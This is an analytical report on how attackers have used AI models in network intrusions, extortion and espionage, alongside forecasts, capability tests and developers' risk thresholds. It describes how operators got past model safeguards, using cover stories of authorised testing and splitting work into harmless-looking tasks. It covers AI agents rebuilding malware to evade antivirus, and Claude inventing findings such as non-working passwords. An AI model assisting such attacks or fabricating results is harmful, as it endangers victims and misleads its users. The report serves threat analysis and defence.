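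Few attackers seemed to use AI after breaking in until recently. Only 6.5% of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied involved moving through a victim's network. The clearest evidence of such use comes from three operations that Anthropic uncovered between mid-2025 and August 2026.

### Jobs that took skilled people

Free programs have long been able to list the machines on a network, try a password on all of them and copy files. The attacker still had to choose the right program, read the results and decide what to do next, which required knowing the victim's kind of system fairly well. Language models can now do much of the reading and deciding. The last column of this table draws on the three operations.

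| Job after entry | What people did | What AI has done |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the network | Listed machines and worked out what each was for | Mapped a whole network and catalogued hundreds of services |
| Gaining privileges | Tried stolen passwords on one system after another | Tested each stolen login and recorded what it opened |
| Sorting stolen data | Read through files for anything valuable | Ranked the data by its value to a spy or an extortionist |
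| Avoiding detection | Rewrote malware that security products had recognised | Checked for detection, then rebuilt the malware |
| Extortion | Looked up the victim's revenue and wrote a note | Read the victim's accounts, suggested a sum and wrote the note |

Models also help attackers with unfamiliar systems. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a hacking group, probably linked to China, that was attacking Windows computers but also came across cloud systems it knew less well. The hackers asked Gemini how to use the access tokens they had obtained and how to see what was running on the cloud systems.

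AI's effect on speed is harder to judge. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An expert in that type of system might have been as fast, but a gang would need an expert for every type its victims use.

### Seventeen victims in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

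The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, then helped with the break-ins and collected passwords from inside the networks. It also wrote disguised versions of a tool so that Windows' built-in antivirus wouldn't recognise it, and suggested further disguises when some failed.

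The criminal never encrypted anything and relied entirely on threatening to publish stolen data, so the extortion depended on finding each victim's most damaging material. Claude went through the data, picked out items such as patient records and bank details, and suggested a ransom based on the victim's finances. Its ransom notes quoted exact financial figures and named the regulations that made a leak especially awkward for that victim. Claude also drew up "profit plans" with other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing people named in it. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, though elsewhere in its report Anthropic says some demands exceeded $500,000.

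If the criminal worked alone for 160 hours that month, each of the 17 victims took a little over nine hours on average, including the break-in. That would be very fast for one person who had to search a network, read the records and write a tailored threat. But some of the 17 may have lost little, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. The case is good evidence that AI saved labour, but it doesn't show how much the criminal earned.

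### AI's share of a spying campaign

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues later gave this group the maximum risk score.

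For each attack, a person entered a target into a framework the group had built around Claude Code. The framework divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude explored the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried the passwords it found and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. It also kept records so another operator could take over. People gave permission before Claude exploited a flaw, used stolen passwords to go further into a network, or made the final decision on which data to take.

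Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator worked for 5 to 20 minutes. Anthropic's shorter summary says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. If each decision took no more than 20 minutes, the longest operator time in these examples, an operator needed at most two hours per victim.

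The percentage is a rough estimate that Anthropic inferred from the pace, volume and pattern of activity. Volume is an imperfect measure of the AI's share of the work, because an AI agent may send hundreds of requests to do what a person does with one well-chosen command. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected the attack's speed in its summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

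Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which takes skill. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over the campaign

Security researchers were divided about the report. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the withdrawn 80% claim about ransomware, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. He added that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which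 ordinary tools could have done just as well.

Their comments appear in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, along with a reply from Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team. Klein said that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and other partners. He agreed that people had done a great deal, and called building the framework the hardest part of the whole system. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken "a team of about 10 folks". (The article also says that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but 30 was the number of targets.)

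Beaumont is right that the techniques were familiar, and Anthropic itself reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. But this isn't evidence against the claim that the group needed fewer people, as a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues. It says that one would expect the group to use open-source tools, and that the framework let one person do much more hacking.

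Easterly's question is harder to answer because the fair comparison is with a skilled team that already has scanners and scripts, and Anthropic hasn't published how it arrived at ten people. The figure fits Anthropic's other estimate, since someone who does only 10 to 20% of the work on each target can cover five to ten times as many. But both numbers come from the same company, so their agreement adds little evidence.

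Neither number includes the time that people spent building the framework. If building it took 1,000 hours and it saved 32 to 36 of the 40 hours each intrusion would otherwise have needed, then over 30 targets it would save 960 to 1,080 hours, about as many as it took to build. Over 300 targets it would save about ten times that. Anyone can now skip most of the building work by downloading an open-source framework such as ARTEX. People who can get good results from models still seem to be in demand. Sophos (2026), a British security company, found that some people on criminal forums were hiring prompt engineers, though others there doubted that AI would change their operations.

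It is unclear why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when the company was likely to notice. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted people to see what they could do. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Claude Code was good at the work. Evidence from outside Anthropic now supports the company's main claim that agents can carry out much of an intrusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant, applies the term "highly-automated" to recent intrusions in which attackers used agentic frameworks.

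### Malware rebuilt after each detection

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group. Its behaviour matches public accounts of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with an emphasis on military drones. It used AI to automate phishing and for other tasks.

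Antivirus products recognise much malware by its signature, a pattern that identifies a known malicious file. When a security company adds a signature, the attackers have to change the program, which used to take a programmer's time. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until none flagged it, then put the new version on a server ready for use. People mainly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions.

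Suppose security companies need four days to recognise each new version of a piece of malware, and a programmer then needs two weeks to replace it. The malware works for four days out of every 18, or 22% of the time. If AI agents can replace it in one day, it works for four days out of every five, or 80% of the time, even though the defenders are as quick as before.

Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, although it says only that attackers can "at least in theory" stay ahead of new detections. It doesn't report how often the agents rebuilt the malware or how long the new versions lasted. Its argument also applies only to security products that detect known files. Other products watch what a program does, and a password stealer has to read the saved passwords however often someone rewrites it. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026)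 argues that existing behavioural detection stops AI-written malware. McBroom works for Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells behavioural detection products, but the reasoning also holds for its competitors' products.

The group also used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and collected files from victims' cloud storage without anyone present. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also combined hotel guests' records with data from their own devices to choose whom to pursue next. The work of going through stolen files used to limit spies as well as criminals, because the files are of little use until someone has done it.

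A person still chose each target, so the case mainly suggests that AI can help a small team of spies keep more operations going. It is weaker evidence that AI can run a spying programme on its own.

### Malware that asks a model what to do

In all three operations, the attacker used the model from outside the victim's systems. Some attackers have tried building malware that connects to a model and requests new code or commands while it runs on a victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 report lists five malicious programs with unusual AI features, three of which the group had seen in real operations.

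The best-known example is PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. But its developer had switched off the part that would install the new code, and Google found that the malware couldn't yet compromise a victim's device. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in 2025. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The malware was disguised as an image-generation program. In the background, it prompted Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, for commands to gather information about the computer and copy the user's documents, then ran whatever Qwen returned.

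An ordinary program with those commands written into it would have stolen the same documents. Leaving them out gives antivirus software less to recognise, and the model may word them differently each time. But the malware then depends on an outside service that can cut off its access, and it may fail on the victim's machine if the model gives a wrong answer. GTG-20006 avoided both problems by having its agents rebuild and check the malware before sending it out.

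Later examples haven't changed this conclusion much. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes HONESTCUE, malware that gets part of its code from Gemini while it runs. As of February 2026, Google had not linked it to any attack campaign. PROMPTSPY uses a model to interpret the state of the victim's system and generate commands to suit it. In May, Google Cloud described it as a sign of a shift towards autonomous attacks. That kind of malware would be more useful than PROMPTSTEAL because it could adapt to an unfamiliar computer, which a fixed script can't do.

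Sophos reviewed a year of cases, to the end of June 2026, from its service that monitors customers' systems and responds to attacks. It had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, but the review confirmed only 34, and nearly all of those involved fake AI products that installed ordinary malware. Malware that contacts an AI model is easier to identify than most uses of AI, so its near absence from these cases is fairly good evidence that it has mattered little.

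### When AI gets attackers caught

Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, told a Dublin conference in November 2026 that AI had made many attacks less effective. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports several of her examples. Proofpoint often finds AI-written malware that doesn't work or whose comments don't match what the code does. A fraud group known for convincing imitations of US government agencies began sending emails whose text didn't match the subject line or was missing. Attackers also used models to write exploits for a set of browser flaws from the published patch notes, but these often misbehaved and were easy for defenders to spot.

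Larson calls the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense", though she agrees that AI lets them work faster and on a larger scale. Her examples probably overstate how often AI causes mistakes, because bad AI-written work is easier to recognise than good work. They are also more about emails, malware and exploits than about what attackers do inside a network.

Mistakes could do attackers more harm once they are inside. A spammer who sends a blank email loses one recipient, but an intruder who runs the wrong command may alert the victim's security staff and lose access to the whole network. Suppose each action has a 0.5% chance of setting off an alarm. A careful person who needs 100 actions has about a 39% chance of setting off at least one alarm, and an AI agent that takes 300 actions to do the same job has about a 78% chance. The agent may still be the better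 choice for the attacker if it finishes before anyone responds.

Unit 42 found a case in 2026 where AI did worse than its user. A Chinese-speaking attacker in Zhuhai connected DeepSeek to an open-source agent called Hermes and gave it orders by chat message. The agent searched for exposed systems, downloaded public exploits and tried them on its own. After failing against one product, it researched others and switched to a more promising one, but it didn't get into anything. Over the same period the attacker, working by hand with ordinary methods, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

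The agent then made a worse mistake. When the attacker asked for a file server, it started one that shared the attacker's whole home directory with the internet, including keys, target lists and logs of the attacks. Unit 42 learned about the operation through this exposure. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, an Iranian group made a similar mistake in 2025. It asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

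Unit 42 argues that the Zhuhai agent came close to breaking in, because its targets happened to have settings that blocked the exploits. Its estimate that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes seems too high, since the agent sampled about 100 addresses and checked about 40 of them, which a simple script could also do quickly. The case is a good reason not to assume that autonomous attacks are effective. But the agent failed to get in, so the case doesn't show how well an agent would do after a break-in.

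### Labour and exploits

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that "the risk from AI adoption is more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", meaning all the stages of an attack, than in exploit development, which many commentators focus on. It argues that AI now does the work that used to separate well-funded groups from everyone else.

The claim fits most of the evidence. Many groups already have more ways in than they can use, because attackers can get in with stolen passwords or public exploits. GTG-1002 relied on standard tools, and the extortionist needed no new kind of attack. Anthropic doesn't obviously benefit from making this claim, because it implies that attackers gain a lot from the models it sells to everyone, not only from the restricted ones that are best at finding flaws.

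Anthropic's evidence can't establish the comparison, though, because Anthropic sees the people who run their operations through Claude. Someone who uses a model for one afternoon to write an exploit and does everything else by hand leaves a much less striking record. Anthropic also warns that autonomy and harm are different things, and says a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

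*Ransomware 3.0* argues that automation will make smaller victims worth attacking, but none of the three operations shows this happening yet. The lowest demand Anthropic reports from the August 2025 case was $75,000. A demand of that size would have been profitable without AI if an operator's time is worth $50 an hour and one victim in ten pays, since a 40-hour intrusion would then break even at an average ransom of $20,000.

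If AI cut the work after entry by 90%, the gang of four could handle 160 victims a month but would still have only 100 logins. It would then gain more from new ways to break in than from further savings on labour. Spies who want to get into one well-defended ministry may already be in that position, because they have enough staff for a single target and lack only a way in.

Exploits and labour also make each other more valuable. When a flaw opened 500 networks overnight, the gang used to be able to attack only 16 a month, because it couldn't get to the others before their owners installed the patch. If AI did nine-tenths of the work after entry, the gang could attack 160 a month.

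## What forecasters expected and what happened

Attackers used AI inside victims' networks sooner than the official British forecast had suggested. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would give attackers little or no help with lateral movement over the next two years. Attackers were using Claude for lateral movement before those two years were up.

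The NCSC followed this with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. That December, *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (deSouza, 2025) summarised Google's Cybersecurity Forecast for 2026 and added predictions from Google Cloud's security advisers.

The NCSC uses a fixed scale in which "unlikely" means a probability of about 25 to 35%, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. About three in ten events that the NCSC calls unlikely should still happen, so a single one happening doesn't prove the forecast was bad. An "almost certain" event that fails to happen is much stronger evidence of a bad forecast. Most of Google's predictions don't include probabilities.

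| Prediction | Made | Period | Record by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes deception more effective | Jan 2024 | Two years | Far cheaper, little sign that more of it works | Too high |
| AI gives little or no help with lateral movement | Jan 2024 | Two years | Claude did this work in real intrusions in 2025 | Too low |
| Attackers exploit known flaws faster with AI | May 2025 | To 2027 | Working exploits within a day of an announcement | Right |
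| Criminals repurpose AI tools for penetration testing | May 2025 | To 2027 | ARTEX and similar frameworks | Right |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | May 2025 | To 2027 | Close, but people still set the goals | Open |
| First sustained campaigns by AI agents that find and exploit flaws | Dec 2025 | 2026 | ARTEX attacks since at least August | Right |
| Much AI-written malware doesn't work | Dec 2025 | 2026 | Many broken exploits and programs | Right |

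### Too much from phishing, too little inside networks

In a 2024 assessment, the NCSC rated how much it expected AI to help three kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack. Its highest rating, "significant uplift", was for novices using social engineering. The NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would make deception more effective, more efficient and harder to detect. It also expected that by 2025 even people who understood security would find it difficult to tell whether an email was genuine.

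AI did make deception more efficient, since a personalised email now costs a few cents. But generic AI emails did no better than human ones in Czybik and colleagues' trial, and phishing's share of breaches stayed flat. The NCSC had reasoned that AI would remove the language mistakes that often give phishing away, but those mistakes apparently weren't the main reason most phishing fails. The forecast may still prove right for criminals who write in a foreign language, whom the phishing trials didn't cover.

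The forecast about lateral movement was wrong for a different reason. The NCSC expected that work inside networks would continue to rely on human expertise, and that only groups with good training data, AI specialists and money would manage the more sophisticated uses. It was assuming that attackers would build a specialised AI, perhaps from a government's collection of malware. The extortionist whom Anthropic described in August 2025 did not train a model and used Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool. An AI that is good at reading error messages and fixing scripts turned out to be useful inside a network too.

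For most attackers, though, the low rating was roughly right. Only 6.5% of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, up to March 2026, involved lateral movement. The NCSC had also said it was assuming no major breakthrough in AI.

### Predictions about automation

The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. Whether the first forecast has held depends on what counts as "advanced" and "end-to-end". The exploit_agent framework went from patch to attack without a person but has no confirmed victims, while ARTEX has many victims but mostly gets in through ordinary weaknesses. The forecast about skilled attackers looks less accurate, since the FBI thinks novices can use ARTEX too. The NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely".

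It was more accurate about where the tools would come from. It predicted that skilled criminals would probably get around the safeguards on commercial AI penetration-testing tools and offer the results as a service, which would help novices. With ARTEX, criminals didn't even have to buy the tool from other criminals.

Crystal Lister, one of Google's advisers, predicted that 2026 would bring the first sustained campaigns in which AI agents find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The FBI has seen ARTEX attacks since at least August, so this came true months before the year ended. Another adviser, Bob Mechler, thought the telecoms industry might see the first major AI-driven breach. The ARTEX attack on ConnectWise was major, but ConnectWise isn't a telecoms company. Martin reports that ARTEX was apparently also behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

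Other predictions from Google are too vague to score. deSouza called the user the weak link and expected a wave of AI-driven attacks on employees. A colleague, Jorge Blanco, expected failures in managing logins and permissions to be the main way into large companies. A breach in which an employee gives away a password that opens far too many systems would fit both predictions. The newsletter also included a prediction that AI use would go from the exception to the norm among attackers, but nobody counts the attackers who don't use AI.

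The NCSC predicted in both assessments that AI would improve existing methods rather than create new ones, and this prediction has held up best. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials or social engineering. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through internet-facing applications, phishing, valid accounts or remote-access services. The NCSC is partly assessing its own prediction here, but CISA, Google and Anthropic reached much the same conclusion from their own cases.

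### What models could do in tests

Each forecast was reasonable given the models of its time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025, models began to complete tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience. Forecasters at the start of 2024 would have had to predict that change to forecast lateral movement correctly.

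AISI's own estimates of progress also proved too low. It measures the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a fixed limit on how much text the model may process. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

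Then Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the revised rate, but Sonnet 4.5 had come out only about seven months earlier. The exact rate of progress is unknown because six tasks are a small sample, some of the expert times are estimates, and AISI's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models.

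AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a real intrusion. The first two each simulate a small company network that nobody is defending, and the model starts with access already gained. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first AI to finish one of them, the 32-step The Last Ones, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports. AISI noted that the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks two years earlier. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The new version was also the first model to solve the other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

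Steady progress can look sudden when a task has many steps. If a model had an independent 90% chance of completing each step, it would finish all 32 only about 3% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it would finish 60% of the time, which is the newer Mythos Preview's completion rate. Real models can often retry a failed step, so these per-step figures aren't estimates of their actual reliability. Someone who counted only completed runs would have missed most of the earlier progress.

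Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, researchers have used the model to exploit some of Apple's best-known security features, so its abilities extend beyond simulations.

By December, AISI had a much harder test, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Those two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and costing an estimated $50. Even allowing for luck, 12 out of 12 suggests a true success rate of at least 78%.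 AISI admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI used versions of the models without their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Defenders often notice ARTEX because it is noisy, but no security team was monitoring the test, so noise could not get the model stopped. A company with security staff on duty might have stopped it early in those five hours.

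### Why the strongest models are missing from the cases

Anthropic found that nobody used Fable or Mythos for malicious cyber activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The first Mythos model appeared in April, so attackers had at most five of those nine months to misuse one.

Restricted access probably explains most of the absence of Mythos. Few organisations had it, and the criminal who looked for an unreleased Claude model never broke into Anthropic's systems. Restricted access is a weaker explanation for the absence of Fable. Anthropic described the November 2026 versions of Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with Fable generally available under strong cyber safeguards and Mythos open only to organisations that apply. If earlier versions of Fable were available on similar terms, attackers could have signed up. Someone did misuse a Fable or Mythos model for distillation, or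 training another AI on its answers.

Safeguards are a better explanation for Fable. An attacker who gets refusals from Fable but help from Sonnet has good reason to use Sonnet. Anthropic says the safeguards on its strongest models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Attackers have often got around the safeguards on its other models, and nobody outside the company has shown how much harder that is on Fable.

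Many attackers also don't need a better model. Most of the ARTEX users whom investigators examined relied on cheap DeepSeek models. If lack of access were the main obstacle, more attackers would presumably use the best model they could get. Price can't be the only reason they choose cheap models, because $50 for a run is trivial to someone hoping for a $75,000 ransom. The cheap models also refuse less, and a developer can't ban someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

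Spies who need to break into one well-defended target may succeed only with the newest model. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always did. Spies should therefore be the first to want the strongest models, and criminals with a long list of weak targets should be the last.

Slow adoption of new tools explains little of the gap. Attackers began using ARTEX soon after its release, and Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread since 2025 to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals.

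Finally, Anthropic may have missed some misuse. If ten groups had misused its strongest models and it had a 30% chance of noticing each one, it would have missed all ten only about 3% of the time. With only two groups, it would have missed both 49% of the time. Finding nothing is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse, but weak evidence against one or two careful groups of spies. The finding also covers only one company, and Google found that exploit_agent was connected to several frontier models.

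### How long attackers take to catch up

The time between a model first showing an ability in a test and the first known attack using that ability roughly measures how much warning defenders get. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026. The FBI says ARTEX attacks began in August or earlier, at most about four months later, and Google described exploit_agent in November, seven months later. The comparison is inexact because ARTEX users mostly ran weaker models and a person set the goal of each attack.

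If use includes attacks that people supervise, attackers were using frontier AI before any model finished The Last Ones. Anthropic described GTG-1002's campaign, in which people supervised Claude, in November 2025, five months earlier. A model counts as finishing a range only if it completes every step alone, but an attacker can help when it gets stuck. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete a 32-step range only 19% of the time, but a person would need to help with just one or two steps in an average run.

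Attackers seem to follow even more quickly in turning patches into exploits. In the PaperCut case, a campaign using exploits that attackers had probably built with AI came about three days after the researchers' AI-written exploits. But other researchers may have done something similar with other flaws months earlier, and attackers already had working PaperCut exploits before the announcement, so the three-day lag is best treated as a minimum.

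A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable guess for mostly automated intrusions, but anything from zero to more than a year would fit the evidence. The guess is based on one test and a few attacks, and the attacks are dated by their first report, which may have come long after attackers started. The lag will also be longer if a developer holds back its best model and shorter if a programmer publishes a good framework.

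The AISI report put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed models. By that rough measure, attackers would have had an open model as capable as April's Mythos Preview between August and December 2026, and would have one that can solve Zero Energy between April and August 2027. That range comes from general measures of ability, so the gap in hacking could be longer, especially if developers remove material about cyberattacks from the training data.

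### Forecasts to 2028

The NCSC has extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and its annual review. In June, its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke at RUSI, a defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. In November, Constantin reports, the NCSC called it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on such infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations.

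The forecast about states looks cautious. Hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea were already using AI in 2025 and 2026, so whether the forecast comes true mostly depends on how often they must use it to count as "routinely". The ransomware forecast depends on what counts as AI-powered malware. If the term includes an ordinary program that a chatbot helped to write, a qualifying attack may already have happened. If it means malware that uses a model while it runs, known cases are still rare, and a probability of 80 to 90% is bold.

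Horne also warned in November of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, according to a close paraphrase in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. He pointed to the number of flaws software makers are now fixing, including more than a thousand in one month by the Linux kernel project alone. Martin adds that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Google's figures show that exploitation rose in 2026, but by less than disclosures.

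In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the US, had warned that AI would transform cyber operations and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It was right about the timing, as the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen began about three months later. But attackers are still exploiting familiar weaknesses, so "transform" seems too strong for the attacks themselves.

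The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they own their systems and can change them. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that attackers will probably gain more in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Both forecasts could be right, but only if defenders use the time they have to improve their systems.

Horne didn't say how large a rise would be unprecedented. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. A jump in reports could just mean that more victims are reporting attacks, so the number rated nationally significant will be the better figure to compare with next year's.

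## What evaluations of AI cyber capability should measure

Before releasing a new model, the large AI developers test how well it can hack, which helps them decide what safeguards it needs and who may use it. Most of these tests concern software flaws, but attackers have also used AI to research victims, hold conversations, exploit stolen keys and work inside networks. Whether the tests should change depends on whether they are meant to describe today's attacks or to warn of worse ones.

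### What current tests ask a model to do

The oldest common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the model has to break into a deliberately faulty system to read a hidden piece of text, the flag. These puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark, but they soon become too easy for new models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one set in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public collection, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the model's test results. Once a model solves every puzzle in a set, the set can't show how much better the next model is.

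Newer tests use real flaws in real programs. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The model gets a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. In each of the 898 tasks in *ExploitGym* (2026), the model already has such an input and must turn it into a working attack. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gives the model 920 flaws to find, trigger and patch.

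| Test | What the model gets | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles such as Cybench | A small, deliberately faulty system | The hidden text |
| *CyberGym* | A real flaw's description and the unpatched code | An input that triggers the flaw |
| *ExploitGym* | A real flaw and an input that triggers it | An attack that gets past common protections |
| *CyberGym-E2E* | The code of a real program | The flaw, an input that triggers it and a patch |
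| AISI's cyber ranges | A simulated company network | A completed intrusion |

Triggering a software flaw is much easier than exploiting it. A malformed file that crashes a document reader has triggered a flaw, but an attacker needs a file that makes the reader run the attacker's own program, and operating systems have protections that make this difficult. The two skills can also improve separately. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at identifying flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Four of the five cyber tests Anthropic reported for Opus 5 were about software flaws. AISI also tested the model on its cyber ranges.

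### Thresholds for cyber risk

Developers compare test results with thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member of this industry body has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also says that thresholds are difficult to set, and the members have set them quite differently.

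OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* has High and Critical capability levels. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

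OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has three tiers. The third closely matches Critical. The second covers models that remove bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The lowest includes "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies". Much of what attackers have done with AI fits that description. The firewall attacker Amazon described exploited weak passwords and mostly failed against decent defences. A model that helped with many such attacks might stay in the lowest tier, unless OpenAI decided that the scale alone put it in the second.

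Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April, Google introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but less than severe. These cover only weapons of mass destruction and risks from AI research and misaligned models. A similar threshold for cyber would be a natural way to cover the common attacks.

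None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is for cyber. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic still addresses the risk by covering cyber offence in a separate framework, which it wrote for Californian law, and by restricting access to Mythos.

### How far developers test deception

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the remaining categories as biological and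 chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Fraud fits these criteria badly because it is old and usually consists of many moderate losses. OpenAI's legal framework gives losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident as an example of severe harm. The losses reported in all the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025 totaled $893 million, which would fall short even if they were counted as one incident.

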